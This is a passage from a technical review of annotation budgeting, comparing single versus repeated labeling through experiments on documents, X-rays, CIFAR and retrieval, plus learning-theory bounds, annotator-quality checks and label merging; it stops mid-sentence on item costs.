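In object detection, annotators draw a box around each object in an image and name it, so they can disagree about whether an object is there, where its edges are and what it is. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023) divided fixed budgets in several ways on two datasets with real repeated annotations, one of pages from historical documents and one of chest X-rays marked by radiologists. The scores are average precision, a measure out of 100 of how well a detector finds the right objects in the right places. Each score is the mean over five random selections of the data.

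| Data | Images × annotators per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Historical documents | 1,922 × 1 | 42.7 |
| Historical documents | 966 × 2 | 41.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 15,000 × 1 | 13.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 7,500 × 2 | 13.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 5,000 × 3 | 13.4 |

On the documents, single labeling scored higher than repeated labeling on the same budget. Spending twice as much to have two people annotate all 1,922 pages gave a score of 41.9, no better than one annotator per page. On the X-rays, it made no difference whether the budget went to more images or more labels per image. Doubling the budget raised the score to 14.8 with two annotators on each of 15,000 images and to 14.7 with three on each of 10,000.

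The radiologists disagreed much more than the document annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.93 on the documents and 0.29 on X-rays with at least one marked finding. Repeated labeling should help more when agreement is low, and single labeling did lose its advantage on the X-rays. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that low agreement was the cause.

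The choice of annotators may have mattered more than the number of judgments per image. Tschirschwitz and colleagues divided the document annotators into four groups and trained a model without each group's annotations in turn. Leaving out the group that supplied 38% of the annotations raised the score to 44.1, higher than the average for any budget split they tried. They suggest that this group was less precise than the others, though they could discover this only after paying for its annotations.

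### Related results from 2026

The experiments in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) bear on the choice less directly, because they test predictions of how a panel of annotators will vote rather than predictions of a correct label. In simulations, spreading a budget evenly over items gave better predictions than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them statistically significant. On three datasets of emotions in conversation, a second extra vote on an item improved predictions by only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

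*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compared methods for choosing which texts to label next. Methods that accounted for annotators' errors trained better classifiers than methods that looked only for informative texts. This supports considering those errors when choosing texts, but the paper doesn't test whether labeling each text three times should be standard practice.

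A similar tradeoff arises in training search engines. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find passages relevant to a query, using relevance labels from a language model. They held the total number of labeled relevant passages fixed and varied the number per query. The score in the table is higher when a relevant passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results.

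| Share of queries used | Relevant passages per query | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 29.83 |
| 50% | 2 | 29.50 |
| 33% | 3 | 27.81 |
| 25% | 4 | 26.57 |

More queries gave better rankings, although the share of relevant passages among the first thousand results hardly changed. The extra labels in this experiment covered new passages rather than giving second opinions on the same passage, so they could teach the model something that a repeated vote could not. They still helped less than new queries did. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the training runs differed in length, from three passes through the data for the first plan to five for the last two.

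### Why the early and later results differ

Simulated errors alone don't explain why repetition did so well in 2008, even though they are independent and therefore easier to correct by majority vote than real ones. When Chen and colleagues repeated their sentiment experiment with artificial errors, single labeling beat three votes by 1.4 points, the same margin as with real errors. Lin and colleagues also simulated all their errors, and single labeling often won.

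The amount of noise is a better explanation. At q = 0.6, 40% of single labels are wrong, compared with about 7% in the word-sense data. When only 7% of labels are wrong, even correcting all of them can help only a little. The early experiments also had small budgets, which left a decision tree with few correct labels to outweigh each wrong one. The mushroom comparison at q = 0.6 stopped at about 5,000 judgments. For trees, Lin and colleagues found that single labeling overtook repeated labeling at about 4,000 judgments with slightly worse annotators and 60,000 with better ones. Their data were different, so these figures don't apply exactly to the mushroom experiment, but single labeling might have caught up there if the experiment had continued.

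Labeling new mushrooms couldn't have continued for long, because they would have run out. Once a buyer has labeled every available item, she can spend the remaining money only on repeated labels. This is common in medicine, where a hospital may have only a few hundred scans of a rare disease. Web text seldom runs out, which is one reason experiments on language so often favor single labeling.

The type of classifier also matters, but the later results don't fit the rule that more flexible classifiers need cleaner labels. DeBERTa-XLarge is far more flexible than a decision tree and could easily memorize 12,000 labels, but it did better with single labels on every task. Pretraining probably helps, because the model already represents similar sentences in similar ways and can learn the pattern shared by the correct labels before it fits the exceptions. Chen and colleagues found no clear relation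 between model size and the best way to spend the budget. Current models are much larger and often need fewer examples to learn a task, so extra items may help less than they did in 2021. Clean labels may also help less if these models are less affected by labeling mistakes, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

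## Why does learning theory often favour one label per item?

A classifier pools judgments across similar items, much as a majority vote pools several judgments of the same item. Suppose 1,000 comments contain the same insult, and annotators label each comment once with 70% accuracy. About 700 comments would be labeled "offensive" and 300 "not offensive". A classifier that has to give all of them the same answer will fit the labels best by choosing "offensive", even though nobody has rechecked the 300 wrong labels. Two more judgments would add two votes to the pool whether they went to one of these comments or to two new comments with the same insult, but the new comments would also show the classifier the insult in two new contexts.

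### What a noisy label is worth

The standard analysis assumes two possible answers and annotators who err with probability η = 1 − q on every item. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets it out as follows. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share R of items. It disagrees with a label if the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1 − R). The total is

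$$\eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

At q = 0.7, a classifier with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 34% of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 20% disagrees with 38%. The better classifier still disagrees less often, so a learner that minimizes disagreements will find it if there are enough labels. But the noise multiplies the gap between the two by 1 − 2η, or 2q − 1, which shrinks it from 10 percentage points to 4.

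It takes more labels to detect a smaller gap. The random error in a measured disagreement rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. In general, n labels of accuracy q are worth about

$$n(2q-1)^2$$

clean ones. By this measure, 12,000 labels are worth 7,680 clean labels at q = 0.9, 1,920 at q = 0.7, and none at q = 0.5.

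*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples any learner needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(2q − 1)², even if the learner receives them as quantum states.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, provide a rough experimental check of the square rule. They added randomly labeled examples to correctly labeled images of handwritten digits. With 10 random labels for every correct one, a neural network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, or 22,000 labels in total. With 50 random labels for every correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, for a total of 510,000, which is 23 times the earlier total. With ten classes instead of two, the counterpart of 2q − 1 is the share of labels that are correct beyond chance, which fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. The square rule predicts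 that the total would grow by a factor of (51/11)², or 21.5.

The rule may be too pessimistic for other kinds of noise. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, derive the same formula for flipped labels as part of a theory of data quality in language-model training. When they trained language models on deliberately corrupted text, the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally with quality. This doesn't contradict the formula, because corrupted words are not the same as wrong labels.

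The formula can also help a buyer choose between annotators at different prices. van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, propose ranking each kind of data by its price and by how much its noise slows learning, then buying the best value first. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and another 80%, the square rule makes a label from the first worth 0.81/0.36 = 2.25 labels from the second, so the first is the better buy if their labels cost less than 2.25 times as much.

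### Three items or one

Three judgments of accuracy q on three different items are equivalent to 3(2q − 1)² clean labels. Merging three judgments on the same item by majority vote gives one label of accuracy M₃(q), which is equivalent to (2M₃(q) − 1)² clean labels.

| Accuracy of one judgment (q) | Three items, one judgment each | One item, three judgments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.37 |
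| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 0.89 | 2.15 |

Single labeling is worth more at every accuracy between 0.5 and 1. To see why, substitute M₃(q) = 3q² − 2q³ and factor:

$$2M_3(q) - 1 = (2q-1)\bigl(1 + 2q(1-q)\bigr).$$

Voting therefore multiplies the worth of a label by (1 + 2q(1 − q))². Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, this multiplier is at most 1.5² = 2.25. But the vote uses three judgments, so it would have to triple the worth of the label to match labeling three items once each. The same argument works for larger votes. A vote of five multiplies the worth of a label by at most 3.52, which is less than the required five.

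When labeling accuracy q exceeds about 0.79, labeling three items once each is better than using all three judgments on one item, even if those judgments would produce a perfect label. A clean label is worth exactly 1, and above that accuracy three single labels are together worth more than 1.

A larger effective dataset may barely improve a classifier that already has many labels. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), doubling the number of labels from 703 raised an image classifier's accuracy from 61.2% to 65.0%, but going from 7,025 labels to 14,049 raised it only from 70.2% to 71.0%. At q = 0.7, single labeling gives about 50% more effective labels. For a classifier like this one, that could raise accuracy by several percentage points when the dataset is small, but by less than one point when it is large.

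### When the argument fails

This comparison assumes that new items are free, that labeling errors are random, and that the learner doesn't memorize the errors. If items cost money or run out, the budget for three judgments can no longer buy labels for three new items, and repeated labeling can be better.

The assumption that errors are random is stronger, because a classifier will learn a shared mistake as though it were part of the task. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) analyzes errors that vary from item to item, and measures how strongly the noisy labels indicate the right answer on each one. When there are two possible answers and no doubt about the truth, this signal is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that an annotator labels that item correctly, or zero if annotators are wrong at least half the time. Part of the classifier's excess error shrinks as the number of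 labels grows. The rest remains however many labels are collected, and depends on the share of items with little or no signal.

More single labels can't lower that floor, and neither can a majority vote where the most common answer is wrong. Errors that depend on the item therefore hurt both plans and aren't in themselves a reason to repeat judgments. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, hardly any method does better than training as if all the labels were correct. They trained a simple linear classifier this way on top of a pretrained image model and got the best results to date on CIFAR-N, a benchmark for learning from noisy labels. This fits the idea that pretraining helps a model average out errors.

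Errors that depend only on the true class are easier to fix. Suppose annotators miss 60% of offensive comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. Ordinary training would teach a classifier to call offensive comments harmless, because that is their most common label, and voting would mislabel even more of them. The labels are still informative because annotators flag offensive comments eight times as often as harmless ones. As van Rooyen and Williamson explain, a learner that knows both error rates can adjust its training objective to recover the right answers. The buyer therefore needs to find out the error rates.

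The case for repetition is clearest when the learner memorizes its training labels. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, study neural networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They consider both the smallest such network and one picked at random from all such networks. If label errors are random with rate η, the network's error rate on correctly labeled test items is about η, even with a large training set. At q = 0.8, that means about 20% with single labels. It would be about 10.4% with three votes per item, so repetition gives lower error when the budget is large enough.

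Real learners often memorize only part of the label noise. The decision trees in Lin and colleagues' simulations presumably did, since single labeling eventually overtook repetition. Stopping training early can also limit memorization. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022), researchers randomly flipped 10% to 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Networks were less accurate once they fitted the noisy labels than they had been partway through training, and the drop was sharper with more noise.

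The best time to stop training isn't always obvious. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested a rule that stops training when a measure of the network's complexity peaks. It found that the rule worked at low noise but failed at high noise, where checking accuracy on held-out items worked better, even though their labels were noisy too. This makes sense if errors are random, because better classifiers still score higher on noisy labels on average.

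### Rating annotators without repeated items

The disagreement formula also offers a way to measure noise without buying repeats. A perfect classifier disagrees with the labels exactly as often as the annotators err. If the best classifier a learner can find disagrees with 20% of the labels, the annotators' error rate is probably about 20%, as long as a classifier of that type could get every item right. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, apply this idea to each annotator separately. Their algorithm alternates between training a classifier and rating the annotators:

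1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Treat its predictions on the training items as provisional answers, and count how often each annotator gives each label when the classifier predicts each class.
3. Use these counts to estimate the probability of each possible answer on each item.
4. Retrain the classifier, weighting the possible answers by their probabilities.

Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated, but two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. The algorithm resembles Dawid–Skene, except that the provisional answers come from a classifier instead of from other annotators. With only one label per item, Dawid–Skene would compare each annotator's answers with themselves and estimate that no annotator makes errors.

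Suppose the classifier in step 1 is right on 85% of items with two possible answers. An annotator who is always right will agree with it 85% of the time, and one who tosses a coin will agree 50%. After 100 labels each, they are easy to tell apart. In step 4, the coin-tosser's labels give each answer a weight of one half, so they have no influence on the classifier.

This fails if the classifier in step 1 memorizes the raw labels, because it will then agree with every annotator. Shared mistakes are also a problem, as they are for Dawid–Skene, because the algorithm will lower its rating of the few annotators who were right.

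Khetan and colleagues prove a limit on the classifier's excess error, meaning how much worse it is than the best classifier of its type. For N judgments with r on each item, the excess error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{C\sqrt{r}}{1-2\beta_r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here C is a constant and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. β_r is an upper limit on the average weight the algorithm gives to wrong answers. Collecting more judgments per item lowers β_r but raises √r, which reflects the smaller number of items the same budget covers. For equally accurate annotators, Khetan and colleagues calculate that single labeling gives the lowest limit on error whenever q is at least 0.825. At q = 0.825, the fraction √r/(1 − 2β_r) is 2.37 for one judgment per item and 2.38 for two or three.

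Below an accuracy of 0.825, the limit is lower for repeated labeling, which seems to contradict the table above, probably because the limit is loose. With one label per item, 1 − 2β_r is about (2q − 1)², so the limit implies that a label's value falls with the fourth power of 2q − 1 instead of the square. But if all annotators are equally accurate, the algorithm's weights don't change which classifier fits single labels best, so the standard analysis applies and favors single labeling at any accuracy above one half. Single labeling is therefore safe above 0.825 under the theorem's assumptions, but an accuracy below 0.825 doesn't mean that buyers should repeat judgments.

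The theorem also requires far more data than most buyers have. For 100 annotators and 95% confidence, it needs about 48,000 judgments from each of them. The algorithm worked with much less in three experiments:

- **CIFAR-10.** Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, of whom about a fifth were always right and the rest guessed at random among the ten classes. A single judgment was therefore right only about 28% of the time. With one label on each of 50,000 images, or about 500 per annotator, the algorithm did almost as well as a version that knew each annotator's true error rates. On a fixed budget, its error was lowest with one label per image. Classifiers that used Dawid–Skene weights instead improved as redundancy rose from one to five.
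- **ImageNet.** The budget was 1.2 million judgments from 1,000 simulated annotators, on photographs in 1,000 classes. The plans ranged from one judgment on each of 1.2 million images to nine on each of about 133,000. The algorithm again had its lowest error with single labels.
- **MS-COCO.** This test used real annotators, who had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each photograph. On a budget of 35,000 annotations, with one to seven per image, single labeling was again best.

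The MS-COCO result is the most informative because the simulated annotators were mostly either perfect or useless, which makes them unusually easy to rate. The MS-COCO result also suggests that the algorithm adds little when each item has many labels. With all nine annotations on each of the 35,000 images, the classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and falsely reported objects, was 0.451 with the algorithm, 0.447 with Dawid–Skene and 0.433 with majority vote. Training on the final, corrected labels gave 0.512.

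Later methods combine the two steps. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) makes each annotator's table of error rates part of the network, starts by assuming that everyone is fairly accurate, and adjusts the tables during training. *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (2023) also learns the tables and the classifier together. Like Khetan and colleagues' method, it assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the true class, so it would not detect that an otherwise accurate annotator misreads sarcasm.

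All these methods need many labels from each annotator, which can conflict with the aim of representing many people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on the error of models that learn from the preferences of different annotators. With a fixed group of annotators, part of the error remains however many examples each of them labels. The bound is lowest when each example gets a freshly drawn annotator. Twenty annotators with 600 labels each would be easier to assess than 12,000 with one label each, but they would represent the wider population less well.

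Single labeling is sometimes a practical necessity. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) assumes one label per item because specialists such as doctors and lawyers have little time for second opinions. Its method instead tries to choose the best specialist to judge each item.

### Overlap samples and known answers

A buyer can label most items once and still check quality by repeating a small sample. With 12,000 judgments, she could label 11,400 items and get a second judgment on 600 of them, giving up only 5% of the items. If two annotators are equally accurate and err independently, the probability that they agree is A = q² + (1 − q)², which rearranges to

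$$2A - 1 = (2q-1)^2.$$

The agreement rate therefore shows directly how much a single label is worth. If the pairs agree on 68% of the sample, each label is worth 0.36 clean labels and q is 0.8, give or take about 3 percentage points. The sample is much less informative about individual annotators, because 40 annotators would have only 30 comparisons each, barely enough to spot someone who is guessing.

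Overlap can't reveal mistakes that annotators share, but buyers can check for them by including items with known answers, often called gold or control questions. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes schemes that hide these questions at random among ordinary ones and base pay on the results. In one scheme, annotators can skip questions they are unsure about. Each skipped control question reduces their pay, and each correct answer multiplies it.

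*SemStyle* (2018), which collected judgments of image captions, required annotators to get at least 70% of the known-answer questions right. The researchers revised or removed questions that annotators kept failing, since the "known" answer might be the problem. They also added test questions from items on which three annotators had all agreed. This takes little extra work, but it favors easy items, so annotators' scores will probably overstate their accuracy on the rest. If all three made the same mistake, it can also lead to later annotators being scored against a wrong answer.

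A short test can misclassify many annotators. If the test has ten questions with two possible answers each and a pass mark of 70%, someone who guesses has a 17% chance of passing, and an annotator with an accuracy of 0.8 has a 12% chance of failing. With twenty questions, these chances fall to 6% and 9%. In the simulations in *Cheaper and Better* (2015), more control questions also led to better choices of annotators, because they made the estimates of reliability less noisy.

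*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb, from research on numerical estimates such as prices, that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels an annotator provides. An annotator who labels 400 items would get 20 control questions. The paper also warns that annotators start to recognize the questions if the buyer reuses a small set. *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2020) avoids this problem by training a separate network on each annotator's labels and testing the networks on items with known answers, which the annotators never see. However, each annotator has to provide enough labels to train a network.

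AI assistants make checking harder. If two annotators copy their answers from the same assistant, they will agree even when it is wrong, and an overlap sample will make their work look accurate. Items with known answers can expose the copying, but only where the assistant is wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies annotators who may rely on AI in this way, and treats their accuracy as depending on how much effort the pay encourages. The buyer pays a bonus for correct answers on seeded "sentinel" tasks, and the budget must cover the bonuses and the cost of building the tasks and verifying their answers.

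## Should several labels on one item be merged or kept separate?

A buyer who has paid for several judgments on an item can merge them into one label before training or give the learner every judgment. This choice affects what the learner predicts and how much the extra judgments were worth.

### Three votes to two

Suppose three of five annotators choose answer A and two choose B. Most classifiers train on the logistic loss, which is −ln p when the model gave probability p to the recorded label. After a majority vote the recorded label is A, so the loss keeps falling until p = 1. With separate labels, the average loss over the five judgments is

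$$-\bigl(0.6\ln p + 0.4\ln(1-p)\bigr),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.6. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01 on the merged label. On the separate labels its loss is 1.85, compared with 0.67 for a model that answers 0.6. Training on a soft label of 0.6 gives exactly the same loss as training on the five judgments.

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies. When it gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6, about 60% of judgments on such comments should be "toxic". Merging labels by majority vote makes the model less calibrated, and adding more votes increases the error. If 60% of potential annotators would choose A on each of many similar items, the majority of five annotators will choose A on 68% of the items, and the majority of 25 will choose it on 85%. A model trained on the merged labels learns a probability of 0.68 or 0.85 for A, while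 one trained on the separate labels learns 0.6 in both cases.

But 0.6 is right only if the probability is meant to describe annotators. Suppose the question has a correct answer, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and annotators are independently right 80% of the time. The two votes for B then cancel two of the votes for A, which leaves one vote for A, so A is correct with probability 0.8. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) proves that a vote weighted in this way by annotators' true error rates is perfectly calibrated. For plain vote shares, it proves that the average error is small if the crowd is almost always right. Labeling errors also bias the measured calibration error when the goal is to check calibration against the truth. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), averaging repeated labels or taking a majority vote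 doesn't in general remove this bias.

Merging labels makes a model much worse at predicting annotators, but the harm is mostly easy to repair. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on majority labels and on vote shares to grade the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments with five labels each. They measured the Brier score, which is the squared gap between predicted and actual vote shares, so lower is better.

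| Adjustment after training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.155 |
| Small correction fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 0.137 |

Even temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by a single number, brought the first model down to 0.182 when fitted only to majority labels. The training target had little effect on which severity level received the highest probability. The F1 score, averaged over levels, was 0.685 with majority labels and 0.696 with vote shares.

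The correction worked as well with one label per comment as with all five, and Bisharat and colleagues got a Brier score of about 0.146 either way. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found the same on pairs of sentences with 100 human answers each. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels left average calibration errors of 10.6% and 11.6% in two language models. Fitting it to one randomly chosen answer per pair reduced the errors to 2.8% and 3.2%, slightly below the errors from fitting it to all the answers. One answer per item is enough because, over many items, randomly chosen answers occur in the same proportions as annotators' answers overall. A buyer who wants calibrated predictions of annotators' answers therefore doesn't need repeated labels for training, but a sample of them is still useful for checking the result.

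### A shared rule and many annotators

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out how merging affects learning in a simplified model. There are n items, each described by a list of features x, and k annotators judge every item. All annotators share a hidden linear rule θ, and each independently answers "yes" with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}.$$

The direction of θ sets the boundary between "yes" and "no". Its length determines how quickly annotators become more certain as items get further from the boundary. A learner needs only the direction to classify items, but it needs both to give calibrated probabilities.

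Cheng and colleagues compare logistic regression on all the labels with logistic regression on majority votes. The table shows how the results change as k grows when the features are normally distributed and the number of items is large.

| | Separate labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, model correct | falls as 1/k | falls as 1/√k |
| Estimated length, model correct | correct | too large by a factor of about √k |
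| Variance of the direction, model wrong | stops falling | falls as 1/√k |
| Estimated length, model wrong | off by a factor that doesn't grow with k | too large by a factor that grows as √k |

If the model is correct, keeping 100 labels per item separate reduces the variance to a hundredth of its value with one label, while merging them by majority vote reduces it only to roughly a tenth. An item helps to locate the boundary only if its label could plausibly have gone either way. When the number of labels per item, k, is large, this is true of the merged label only for items very close to the boundary, and the share of such items shrinks as 1/√k. For the other items, the majority vote shows only which side of the boundary they are on, while the vote shares also show how far away they are.

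Cheng and colleagues hold the number of items fixed as k grows, so their comparison treats the extra labels as free. On a fixed budget, n = B/k. With separate labels, the variance is proportional to 1/(nk), which equals 1/B whatever k is. Three separate labels on each of 4,000 items would then locate the boundary as well as one label on each of 12,000. With majority votes, the variance is proportional to 1/(n√k), or √k/B, so it rises with k. Chen and colleagues compared single labels with majority votes in their experiments on language models, so some of the advantage they found for single labels may have come from merging the repeated labels rather than from collecting them. Separate labels match single labels only if there are plenty of items and one linear rule covers them all. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of including rare phrases and topics, which requires new items.

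How much merging loses depends on how many items have labels that are close to a coin toss. If most do, merging loses almost nothing, because even a large vote remains uncertain. If very few do, adding votes can make the estimate of the boundary worse. The merged labels become so clean that a straight line separates them almost perfectly, and logistic regression then has no stable solution, because making the predicted probabilities more extreme always lowers the loss.

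Merging labels discards information that no later analysis can fully recover. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method can beat the 1/√k rate using merged labels alone. They also show that the same merged dataset could come from a few reliable annotators or many unreliable ones, so a learner can't infer how confident the annotators were without knowing how the votes arose. A buyer who stores the individual judgments can still merge them later.

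### When the model of annotators is wrong

Suppose annotators carelessly give the wrong answer on 5% of even the clearest items. Their accuracy then levels off at 95%, but the logistic curve keeps rising towards 100%. Logistic regression on separate labels has to compromise between these slips and the pattern near the boundary. The resulting misfit is the same for every annotator who judges an item, so further judgments on that item can't average it out. The variance takes the form

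$$\frac{\text{misfit} + \text{noise}/k}{n},$$

and only more items can reduce the first term. A majority vote removes most of the slips, and for a clear item it needs only to come out on the correct side. That is why merging is slower when the model is right but sturdier when it is wrong.

This robustness doesn't justify buying many labels per item. On a fixed budget, the expression for separate labels becomes (k × misfit + noise)/B, which is lowest at k = 1. The variance with majority votes still grows as √k/B for large k. In this model, merging is a good way to use repeated labels a buyer already has, but labeling new items would usually have been better.

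Another remedy is to improve the model of the annotators. Cheng and colleagues show that including accurate estimates of each annotator's reliability in the loss restores the faster 1/k rate.

### Tests on photographs

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph. They trained logistic regression on features from a pretrained image network, using between 1 and 35 of the labels for each photograph. Results improved with more labels whether the labels were merged or kept separate, but keeping them separate gave better calibration and fewer classification errors.

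They also used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. Annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and the two methods performed about equally well on the full set. On the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, separate labels did better on both measures. In these tests a classification error meant disagreeing with an annotator, so the method that better predicts annotators may not be right more often.

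In a larger test on CIFAR-10, a neural network generated both the simulated annotators' labels and the true labels. Separate labels again gave the fewest errors. Labels merged by Dawid–Skene or by GLAD, a similar method that also estimates how hard each item is, did better than majority vote, especially when the researchers kept the estimated probabilities instead of picking one answer. But these simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly, which favors separate labels.

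Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, conclude that separate labels are preferable when annotators are very noisy or there are few labels per item. Their theory compares upper limits on the error of each method. For N items, the limit is lower for separate labels if

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-1/\sqrt{\eta}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here α is how much merging lowers the error rate of the labels, η is how many items the separate labels on one item are worth, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. When annotators are almost guessing, merging lowers the error rate only slightly, so α is small and the condition is easier to meet.

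The condition is not much use as a practical rule. With three labels per item, η can be at most 3, so at 95% confidence the condition holds only for datasets of up to 29 items if annotators are right 80% of the time, or up to 116 items if they are right 60% of the time. Since the theorem compares worst-case bounds, separate labels may still do better in practice on much larger datasets.

Wei and colleagues also trained neural networks on real labels for CIFAR images. The table shows the networks' test accuracy with the standard loss. Accuracies are comparable only within each row because CIFAR-10N has more training images than CIFAR-10H.

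| Dataset | Share of single labels that are wrong | Labels per image | Majority vote | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | about 18% | 3 | 89.52% | 89.77% |
| CIFAR-10H | under 10% | 5 | 80.69% | 79.65% |
| CIFAR-10H | under 10% | 49 | 81.66% | 80.81% |

The advantage of separate labels on CIFAR-10N could easily be chance (p = 0.708), but the paper presents it as a win because it wrongly treats p-values above 0.05 as evidence of a difference. The advantage of majority vote on CIFAR-10H is better supported, with p-values of 0.033 for fewer than 15 labels per image and below 0.001 for 15 or more. In simulations, separate labels did better on two small datasets with six and ten classes, while merging tended to do better on two datasets with two classes.

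The CIFAR-10H results look different from those of Cheng and colleagues, probably in part because the two papers measure different things. Test accuracy on CIFAR normally means agreement with the dataset's official labels, and a majority vote brings training labels closer to them. The models also differ, since Wei and colleagues trained deep networks and Cheng and colleagues trained linear models on ready-made features. Both papers compared merged and separate labels using the same items and judgments, so neither tests whether the repeated judgments were worth buying.

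### What single labels cannot teach

The argument that single labels are worth more assumed a learner that minimizes its disagreements with the labels. This is very hard to do directly, because a small change to a model usually leaves the number of disagreements unchanged. Practical learners therefore minimize a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. A substitute is *consistent* if minimizing it with unlimited data leads to the best possible decisions. If it isn't consistent, more data of the same kind can bring the learner closer to a wrong answer.

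In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove that merging can make a difference here. One of their examples is ranking three or more options from judgments about which of two is better. For each option, their ranking rule divides one point among the options that beat it, in proportion to how often each did. The option with the most points ranks first.

With one comparison per input, no convex loss is consistent for this problem. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum; the logistic loss is an example.) For three options, the proof works roughly as follows:

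1. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each option gets exactly one point, so they tie, no matter how often each pair comes up.
2. Tiny changes to these preferences can produce any ranking. A consistent loss would have to follow every such change, and a convex loss can do so only if equal scores for A, B and C minimize it when the options tie.
3. Equal scores must therefore minimize the loss even if almost all the comparisons are between A and B. In the limit, they minimize the loss for "A beats B" alone, so the learner has no reason to score A above B, even when A always wins.

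The problem disappears when the number of comparisons per input is at least the number of options. The learner can then calculate each option's points from the observed comparisons and train a model to predict them with a squared-error loss. The learner skips any input where some option never lost a comparison.

This is weaker support for repeated labeling than it might seem. The three comparisons could be A with B, B with C, and C with A, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice. The method can also waste much of the budget. If annotators make three comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of three equally good options, every option loses once only 22% of the time, and the learner skips the other 78% of inputs. The proof also relies on circular preferences, which cannot occur under the Bradley–Terry model used for reward models.

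Cheng and Duchi give a more direct argument for repeated labels when the learner can draw only straight boundaries. They construct cases in which a straight boundary is the best possible classifier, but a learner trained on unlimited single labels draws one almost at right angles to it. Items far from the boundary can cause this if annotators are nearly evenly split on them. The logistic loss on those items is lowest when the predicted probabilities are near one half, and a linear model may have to tilt its boundary to predict them. With enough annotators per item, the majority label on these items is nearly certain, so the model no longer has to tilt its boundary and approaches the right one. A more flexible model could fit the split on those items without moving the boundary elsewhere.

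It is harder to say how many labels per item would be enough. Cheng and Duchi acknowledge that many of their results hold only as that number goes to infinity. In one two-class example, their general guarantee puts no useful limit on the error until each item has more than 118 labels. Guaranteeing an error within 10 percentage points of the best classifier's would take at least 11,800 labels per item. They describe these guarantees as conservative, so far fewer labels may be enough in practice.

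They ran one simulation with a fixed budget of 640,000 labels, divided in several ways, from one label on each of 640,000 items to 1,024 labels on each of 625. They report that the results support the theory. But the simulated annotators became much less reliable on items far from the boundary, which should have been the easiest. Where this distortion began, an annotator's chance of choosing the right one of three classes could drop from 91% to 40%. A buyer could look for this pattern by checking whether annotators in an overlap sample often disagree on items that are easy for the classifier.

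## How does the cost of obtaining an item change the answer?

Most of the calculations so far have treated items as free, as do many studies of training budgets. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, for example, assume that training prompts are already available and count only the cost of annotating them. But a hospital scan or a prompt written by a lawyer costs money before anyone judges it. If an item costs c_I and a judgment costs c_L, a budget of B dollars covers

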